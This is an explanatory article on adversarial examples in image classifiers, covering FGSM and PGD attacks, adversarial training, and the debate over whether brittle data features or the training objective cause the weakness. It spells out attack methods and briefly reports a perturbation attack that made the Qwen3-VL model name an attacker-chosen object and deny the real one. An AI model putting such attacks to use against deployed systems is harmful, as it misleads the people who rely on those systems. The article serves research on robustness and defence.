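# Are adversarial examples caused by the training objective or by features people do not share?

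## How small perturbations fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. The best-studied cases are photographs. An attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see. The network then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep networks and named such inputs "adversarial examples".

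Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not use, and that attackers alter those patterns. Others attribute the problem to training, which optimises average accuracy without requiring stability, so a classifier can be brittle even when it uses features a person would recognise. Judging between these views requires some definitions and a few early results.

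### Classifiers, loss and standard training

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score is its answer. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the scores using adjustable parameters called weights, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

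Training searches for weights that make the network misclassify as few images as possible. The share of misclassified images changes in jumps, because a tiny change to the weights usually alters no label, so it gives the search no slope to follow. Training therefore usually minimises a smooth substitute, the loss, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) explains. For classification, the common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and 0.1 gives −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

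Standard training minimises the average of this loss over unmodified training images. An optimiser, typically some form of stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images and computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process. A slightly altered copy of a training image counts towards the average only if it is also in the data set.

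### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues reversed this procedure. They kept the weights fixed and used an optimiser to find the smallest change to the image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They ran the search on several networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), AlexNet (which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection), and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. It succeeded on every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

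Their other finding was harder to explain. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations computed for the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect is small, but when they scaled the perturbations up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the first, had a 98% error rate on the scaled-up examples.

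A perturbation transfers when it was made for one model but also fools another that was trained separately. An attacker who cannot inspect a system can therefore build a substitute, make perturbations that fool it, and use them against the original system. Transfer is also evidence about the cause of adversarial examples, because a perturbation that exploits an accident in one network's weights should not fool other networks.

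### How large a change counts as small

Most later work fixes the permitted size of the change first and then asks whether any change of that size fools the model. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it needs a norm, a rule for measuring a perturbation δ. Two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and a limit on it lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly across many.

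*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, limits perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 or an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and to an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255 for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 limits are far from equivalent, since a perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The field chose these limits so that the true label should stay the same under any permitted perturbation. They exclude some changes that leave a picture looking the same to a person, such as a slight rotation, which changes many pixel values a lot. Croce and colleagues treat robustness within the limits as necessary but not sufficient.

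### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples sit in improbable "pockets" of the input space, scattered densely like the rational numbers among the reals, so that random sampling almost never hits one although one lies near every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered something simpler. Take a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$. A perturbation η changes the score by $w^\top\eta$. If the attacker may move each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by

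$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

The per-pixel change stays at ε however many pixels there are, while its effect on the score adds up over all of them.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96. If each value moves by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class against one rival and starts at 0.5, the correct class starts with a probability of 62%. The worst perturbation lowers this to about 39% and flips the label, while the random one typically changes it by less than half a percentage point. The two perturbations are equally large by either norm, but the worst one shifts the score about 55 times as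 far. For ImageNet networks with 150,528 input values, the ratio is about 388.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. If so, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image can play the role of the weights, and one step should do most of the damage. Writing $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights θ on image x with label y, the attack is

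$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" named the attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The paper justified this large perturbation limit on the ground that the digits are nearly black and white. Moving a single image along the attack direction produced errors over one wide, continuous range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

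The same account offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If separately trained networks all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce, a perturbation direction that harms one should harm the others. The paper tested this by giving adversarial examples made for the deep network to a plain linear classifier. When both erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model, whose units respond only near particular points, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The paper does not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training should settle on weights that respond so strongly to such perturbations, and later explanations disagree about this.

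### Stronger attacks and robust accuracy

One straight step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss really is linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

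Here α is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the image back whenever a step takes it outside the budget around the original. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual test images and got very similar final losses, so they conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better.

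The linear explanation has a limit, because the loss is often nearly linear over a small perturbation budget but curves over a larger one. FGSM and PGD therefore often produce similar results at small budgets. At the larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to resist FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Checking every permitted perturbation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so testers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may fool the model on more images. A defence can also make gradients useless to the attacker without making the classifier more stable.

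Reported robust accuracy has often been too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. In all but one case, AutoAttack gave a published defence a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 of 49 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

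### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists these attacks, but that standard training never specifies that it should. Adversarial training writes the requirement into the objective. Side by side, the two are

$$\text{standard:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

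where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels. The only difference is the inner maximum. Standard training scores the network on each image as it stands, and adversarial training scores it on the worst version of that image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues, who put the method in this form, approximate the maximum with a few steps of PGD and then update the weights on the perturbed images in the ordinary way.

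Robey compared the two on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and included a control trained on randomly perturbed images. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Unmodified images | Random perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 |
| Standard with random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 |

Random changes barely affect the standard network, but it fails almost completely when the changes are chosen to fool it. Training on random noise does not help, as expected from the linear example. Random signs cancel, so the harmful combination almost never appears during training. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the attack still succeeds on more than half the images, and accuracy on unmodified images drops by ten points.

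That loss of accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones, matching architectures where possible, and found mean accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on the data set and perturbation budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because each update needs several extra passes through the network to compute the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained adversarially. But adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. In the early MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images cut the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

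### What an explanation has to account for

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list the phenomena that a theory of adversarial examples should explain, and note that no theory is widely accepted. The first is that adversarial examples exist for essentially all neural networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. Scale and newer training methods have not removed the problem. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with changes of at most 4/255. In 38% of cases, the model named an object the attacker had chosen, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one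 was. In the experiments in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), models of this kind also scored near zero under attack when they had no robust training.

Adversarial examples transfer between networks less uniformly than the early reports suggest. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 86.0% accurate on PGD examples made on a standard network, but only 64.2% accurate on examples made on a second adversarially trained copy. Later work fits that pattern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD examples transfer weakly between standard classifiers and more strongly among robust ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studied 36 architectures, found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred better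 than those made on standard ones. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for why transfer varies with how both networks were trained, as well as why it happens at all.

When magnified, the perturbations that fool standard networks look like unstructured noise. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this even for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The optimal perturbation raises the classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person would not guess from looking at it that it had anything to do with either digit. This fits poorly with the transfer of adversarial examples between models, which suggests that the perturbations involve something the training data have in common.

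Adversarial training changes the objective but keeps the same images and labels, and it makes networks much harder to fool. The cause of the brittleness must therefore be something the objective can influence. But the improvement is partial and usually comes with a loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. Even if the objective alone causes the brittleness, that loss still needs an explanation.

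## What it means to blame the features or to blame the training objective

The two explanations predict different results from changing the training data. If features are to blame, networks are brittle because the images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Standard training on images without those patterns should then produce a stable classifier. If the objective is to blame, networks are brittle because standard training does not reward stability, so it could produce a brittle classifier even from images that contain only the patterns people recognise.

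To test either prediction, researchers need to define a pattern. Most of the debate uses the definitions from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. How furry the animal looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that nobody has a word for. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

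$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho \qquad (\rho>0).$$

It is γ-robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst that an attacker can do to each image within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \qquad (\gamma>0).$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value that any permitted perturbation δ can produce. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on unmodified images, but an attack pushes its average correlation below zero, so it indicates the wrong class.

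An invented task shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image is on average 0.01 higher in one class and 0.01 lower in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. A single value has a usefulness of only 0.04. The average of all 3,072 has a usefulness of 0.91 and gives the right class 98.7% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift every value by 0.031, about three times the 0.01 shift that distinguishes the classes. The feature's usefulness then drops to −1.95, and it gives the wrong class almost every time.

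Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the general rule for a linear feature, a weighted sum $a^\top x$ divided by its standard deviation:

$$\text{robust usefulness} \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The numerator $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the sum, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the sum's standard deviation over the data. In the invented task, the penalty is 0.0314 × 1 / 0.011 ≈ 2.86, far more than the usefulness of 0.91 from which it is subtracted. If the classes had differed from the midpoint by 0.2 instead of 0.01, the same average would have had a robust usefulness of 0.84. So whether a feature is robust depends on the data set, the norm and the perturbation budget.

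The definitions also show why standard training does not account for robustness. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss is minus the average of $y$ times that total, so each feature contributes $-w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$. This contribution depends on the feature's usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, but not on its robustness. Two equally useful features with the same weight therefore lower the loss equally, even if an attacker can reverse only one of them.

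The definition of a non-robust feature is loose. Goh pointed out that a blend of a robust, useful feature and a brittle, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, although nothing in it is both predictive and fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because for any robust feature, another function agrees with it on every image in the data distribution and differs just outside, so every data set has "non-robust features" in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the formalism allows Goh's blends, but reply that their experiments rule them out. They trained networks on perturbed images relabelled with the attacker's target class. An attack on a blend would flip only its useless part and leave the predictive part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on such images should fail on ordinary photographs, but the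 networks they trained did not. The stronger form of the features claim therefore rests on those experiments, not on the definitions alone.

### Robust is not the same as human-consistent

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". But their definitions mention only perturbations and labels, not people, so it does not follow that a brittle feature is incomprehensible. All four combinations of whether a feature survives an attack and whether people use it occur. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for each combination except the one for handwritten digits.

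| | People use it | People do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives the budget** | Overall brightness, when one class is all-black images and the other all-white | The number of bright pixels, as a sign that a handwritten digit is an 8 (budget 0.4) |
| **The budget can reverse it** | A hairline mark 10/255 darker than its surroundings | A difference of 0.01 in average brightness, hidden in pixel noise |

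The hairline mark is fragile because the attacker can lighten it by 8/255 and darken its surroundings by 8/255, which erases a contrast of up to 16/255. If people judge the class by the mark alone, they will change their answer too, so the result is not an adversarial example. But if the picture has other cues, people can use those, while a network that relies on the mark gets the class wrong. A network can therefore have adversarial examples even if it uses only features people share.

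The digit example comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The number of pixels brighter than one half is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the class fairly well. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 barely affects this count, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and stay on the same side of one half. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust and showed that relying on them can cause errors. One of the team edited digits by hand, within a budget of 0.4 per pixel, to make them look like other digits. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. A model mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate within that budget agreed with the evaluators on only 12% of the edited digits, because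 it kept the original labels, as guaranteed, even though the correct labels had changed.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared twenty adversarially trained networks with standard ones on five benchmarks and found that the adversarially trained ones relied more on image backgrounds. The paper's explanation, derived for linear models, is that an ℓ2 limit caps the total size of the attacker's change to the input. The attacker can concentrate that change on the object if the model uses only the object, but must divide it if the model also uses the background. An ℓ∞ limit applies to every value separately, so using the background gives no such protection unless the background features vary on a larger scale than the object's.

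This tendency holds only under some conditions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies linear classifiers on synthetic data with one feature that always fits the label and one that usually does. Training on ℓ∞-perturbed data reduced reliance on the unreliable feature when the data were moderately biased towards it. When the bias was extreme, it did so only if the reliable feature was easier to separate. These data are far simpler than photographs, so the result qualifies the theory of Moayeri and colleagues more than their measurements on images.

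Blaming "features people do not share" can mean two different things. The explanation from Ilyas and colleagues requires the features to be brittle. Salvatore and colleagues blame the gap between machine and human perception itself, which they describe as exponential. Evidence that networks use brittle features supports the first claim directly, but supports the second only if people also ignore those features.

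### Three ways to blame training

People who say that the objective is to blame can mean at least three things, and each has a different remedy.

One complaint about the training objective is that it averages the loss over unmodified inputs and ignores the worst case near each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes data on which a classifier reaches high accuracy by combining many weak features, while every robust classifier must ignore those features and accept lower accuracy. On such data, an objective that ignores the worst case favours the accurate but non-robust classifier, and the remedy is adversarial training.

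Another complaint is about cross-entropy in particular. If it is right, replacing cross-entropy with another smooth loss, averaged over the same unmodified images, should give a more stable network. Cross-entropy can certainly be higher for a correct classification than for a wrong one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives an example that works out as follows for ten classes. A perturbation that leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, just ahead of all the others, produces a loss of 2.21 and no error. One that gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51 produces a loss of 0.71 and an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* concludes that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the harmless perturbation. But this is a fault in the attack step of adversarial training, and it does not show whether cross-entropy makes standard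 networks brittle in the first place.

The remaining possibility is that the optimiser is to blame. A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and the value of the objective may be nearly the same for all of them. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach one kind of solution among those that fit equally well, and it may favour brittle ones. In that case, the objective contributes only by leaving the choice open. Researchers can test this by changing the optimiser, the starting weights or the length of training while keeping the data and the loss the same.

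These complaints can be hard to tell apart in practice. Ilyas and colleagues describe a data distribution on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate and brittle. Only robust training produces the robust one. Both classifiers get every unmodified input right, so accuracy can't explain why standard training leads to the brittle one. The explanation must be something else in the loss, or the path the optimiser takes. The example does show that accuracy does not always require brittleness.

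### Changing one thing at a time

Causal claims of this kind call for intervention: change one suspected cause, hold the other fixed, and see whether the brittleness goes away.

Adversarial training changes the objective and keeps the data. Ilyas and colleagues introduced a test that changes the data instead. They rewrote the training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, then applied standard training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with results for both interventions. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the last two columns measured under a PGD attack.

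| Training images | Training method | Unmodified test images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Rewritten | Standard | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

At the smaller budget, changing only the training data raises robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%. This refutes the strongest version of the objective claim, that standard training produces a brittle network whatever the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make the same argument in *Discussion and Author Responses* against blaming any single component of standard training, such as stochastic gradient descent or a particular network design. They used all these components to train on the rewritten images, and the resulting networks were somewhat robust.

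At 8/255, nearly all of the benefit is gone. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on rewritten images had gone back to using brittle features, and concluded that a data set does not determine which features a network will learn from it. So the rewriting did not cleanly remove the suspected cause. A second difficulty is that the rewritten images come from an adversarially trained network, so the worst-case objective helped determine their content. A defender of the objective explanation can fairly say that the experiment introduces that objective through the data.

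Changing the objective works much better, with 61.6% at the larger budget. Both explanations predict this improvement, so it does not decide between them. A worst-case loss would help if brittle features cause the problem, because it penalizes using them, and it would also help if the cause is the lack of any requirement for stability, because it adds one.

A more telling test supplies only robust features that people recognise. Nakkiran did this with a deliberately trivial task, telling all-black images from all-white ones. The images were the size of CIFAR photographs, with pixel values near −1 or +1, random noise of up to 0.1, and the wrong label on 10% of them. A linear classifier can withstand any perturbation up to 0.9 on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A perturbation of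 0.01 then changed the network's answer on almost every test image.

So a network can be brittle even when the data contains no brittle features, at least in any ordinary sense of the term. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The brittleness required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels, because the network can memorise a mislabelled white square only by responding sharply to tiny differences between it and the correctly labelled ones. The average training loss keeps falling as it does so. Nakkiran attributes the result to overfitting, which points to the objective combined with a finite, partly mislabelled sample. The experiment doesn't show how much of this carries over to photographs, which have cleaner labels and far richer features.

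### Why both claims can be true

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm", because training that aims only at accuracy uses any signal that helps. They also write that vulnerability is "not necessarily tied to the standard training framework". These statements are consistent if this kind of brittleness requires both predictive features in the data that a small perturbation can reverse and an objective that does not penalize using them. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the brittleness.

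Other kinds of brittleness may remain. Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an adversarial bug when it exploits a blind spot of one trained model without adding or removing any predictive feature of the data. The black and white squares show how such blind spots can arise. Nakkiran concluded that networks have both problems. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the data set is the only cause. For instance, some predictive but brittle features might be learnable only by certain network designs.

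The remaining dispute is narrower and largely empirical. One open question is how many of the adversarial examples that real attacks find depend on predictive features, since fixing bugs will not remove those examples. Another is whether networks trained on realistic images with only human-consistent features would still be brittle and, if so, for which of the three reasons.

### Buckner's third possibility

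The features explanation treats the brittle patterns as real properties of the data, while the older view treated them as noise that a network had overfitted. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues for a third possibility, that they might be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when a method of processing is applied to certain inputs.

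A lens flare is an artefact. You can learn from it where the light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape depends on the lens and is not part of the scene. Buckner's own example is a visual migraine, brought on by sunlight flickering between the trees on a cycling route through a German forest. During the migraine, a jagged arc spread across Buckner's field of view. Buckner had these migraines nowhere else during that stay, so the arc perfectly predicted being in the forest, yet nobody would call it a property of the forest.

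The argument then extends these cases to networks. A pattern that is useful for prediction may not belong to the object, since artefacts can be useful too. Networks transform their inputs through many stages. Those that generate images are known to leave checkerboard patterns in their output, which engineers traced to a design choice and learned to reduce. Brittle features in classifiers might have a similar origin. If so, the design of the network would be partly to blame, and researchers would need a theory of which designs produce which artefacts before deciding what to discard.

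Buckner presents this as a possibility and cautions that a pattern is not an artefact merely because people fail to see it. Some birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot.

The weakest premise is that brittle features depend on processing in a way that recognisable features do not. Buckner has no direct evidence of this for image classifiers, and the premise is hard to state precisely. Crawford and colleagues argue that features in general depend on how a network processes its input, which supports Buckner's emphasis on processing but removes the contrast between the two kinds of feature. If furriness and the brittle patterns both depend on processing, calling only the brittle ones artefacts needs another justification. Buckner concedes much of this, noting that human colour vision has the same problem and that a lens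 flare can be a flaw in one film and a deliberate effect in another.

Two of the tests Buckner proposes would help to decide whether a pattern is an artefact. One is to see whether the same pattern appears under very different methods. Adversarial examples transfer between network designs, which is some evidence that it does, though image networks have enough design in common that they might also share artefacts. The other test is to intervene and see what changes. Treating the migraine would remove the arc and leave the forest as it was, which marks the arc as an artefact. This test suits Buckner's main scientific example, protein folding, because researchers can alter a molecule and observe the result. It is much less use for photographs, because editing a photograph of a cat leaves the cat itself unchanged, whether the edit removes a brittle pattern or the cat's ears.

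## The evidence that predictive but brittle features are responsible

Ilyas and colleagues removed the brittle features from the training images to see whether standard training would then produce a more stable network. In a second test, they left only the brittle features, to see whether a network could learn the classes from them alone. They ran both tests on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They limited the size of all perturbations using the ℓ2 norm.

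### Taking the brittle features out

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the brittle ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network as a filter. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, against perturbations of up to 0.5. Its second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x). The final layer scores the classes using only weighted sums of these numbers, so they are the features the network uses.

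For each training image x with label y, they then built a replacement:

1. Pick another training image x′ at random, whatever its class.
2. Adjust the pixels of x′ by gradient descent until the robust network's features for it are close to those for x.
3. Store the result, $x_r$, with the label y.

The quantity that the second step minimises is

$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

On CIFAR-10, this took 1,000 steps per image. Suppose x is an image of a frog and x′ an image of a truck. The finished image has nearly the same robust features as the frog and is labeled "frog". Anything the robust network doesn't measure should remain as it was in the truck. Because x′ was chosen at random, those remaining truck features are uncorrelated with the label across the data set, and using them doesn't help in training. This reasoning assumes that adjusting one set of features leaves the others unchanged, which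 nobody can check directly.

Rewriting the images might make networks more stable for an unrelated reason, such as a change in pixel statistics. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with g taken from a standard network. The resulting images look more like x′ than x, so a person would see, for example, a truck labelled "frog".

They trained a new network on each set and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

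| Training images | Training method | Unmodified test images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Matched to the robust network | Standard | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Matched to the robust network, starting from noise | Standard | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Matched to a standard network (control) | Standard | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

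The rewriting procedure did not cause the robustness, because the control used the same procedure and produced a network with almost no robustness. The robustness also held against stronger attacks. With up to 2,500 steps of PGD, accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at 48.27%. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the rewritten images do not simply encode the weights of the network that filtered them.

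But standard training on the rewritten images gives a network only part of the robustness that adversarial training does. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues attacked one of these networks on three sets of images. Under attack, it was 77.33% accurate on the rewritten images it had trained on, 62.49% on rewritten versions of the test images, and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. The shortfall therefore comes partly from an ordinary failure to generalise and partly from the difference between rewritten and ordinary images.

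In the control, a network trained on pictures that mostly look like something other than their label reached 87.68% accuracy on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also ran both constructions on Restricted ImageNet, but published those accuracies only as a bar chart.

### Leaving only the brittle features

For the opposite test, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and attacked every image in its training set. For each image they chose a target class t, and used 100 steps of PGD to find the perturbed image that the network most strongly assigned to t:

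$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',t).$$

The perturbation budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, whose images are larger. Each perturbed image was then stored with t as its label. A perturbed image of a cat might be labeled "airplane", although it still looks like a cat. A new network was trained from scratch on only these images and tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

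They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, every class was equally likely, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten kept its own label, and the visible content of an image did not predict its label. In the fixed-shift version, the target was always the next class on the list, so cats were labeled "deer", deer were labeled "dog", and trucks, the last class, were labeled "airplane".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
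|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories behind it are dogs. Unless the test set was rebalanced, those scores mostly reflect how well the networks recognise dogs. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed shift on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so their success is not limited to the heavily used original test set.

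Engstrom and colleagues explain why these results count against the view that adversarial examples are only accidents of a trained model. Suppose the first network relies heavily on a quantity unrelated to the classes, so an attacker can fool it by changing that quantity. A second network trained on the attacked images would learn to rely on the same quantity, because it now matches the labels. It would then fail on ordinary photographs, where the quantity doesn't predict the class. The networks in the experiment did much better than that, so the perturbations must contain something that also predicts the class in ordinary photographs.

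### Why the fixed shift is the harder test

With random targets, a network might still learn the right classes from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can change it by up to 0.1. Half the cats get the label "cat", and the attack raises their feature to 1.1. Half the dogs also get the label "cat", and their feature rises to −0.9. The feature therefore averages 0.1 over all images labelled "cat" and, similarly, −0.1 over those labelled "dog". The feature is robust, since a change of 0.1 can never reverse its sign, but it now correlates weakly with the new labels, and higher values still go with "cat". A network could learn this correlation and classify ordinary photographs without using any brittle feature. Goh measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) and found that it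 can account for a small amount of the accuracy.

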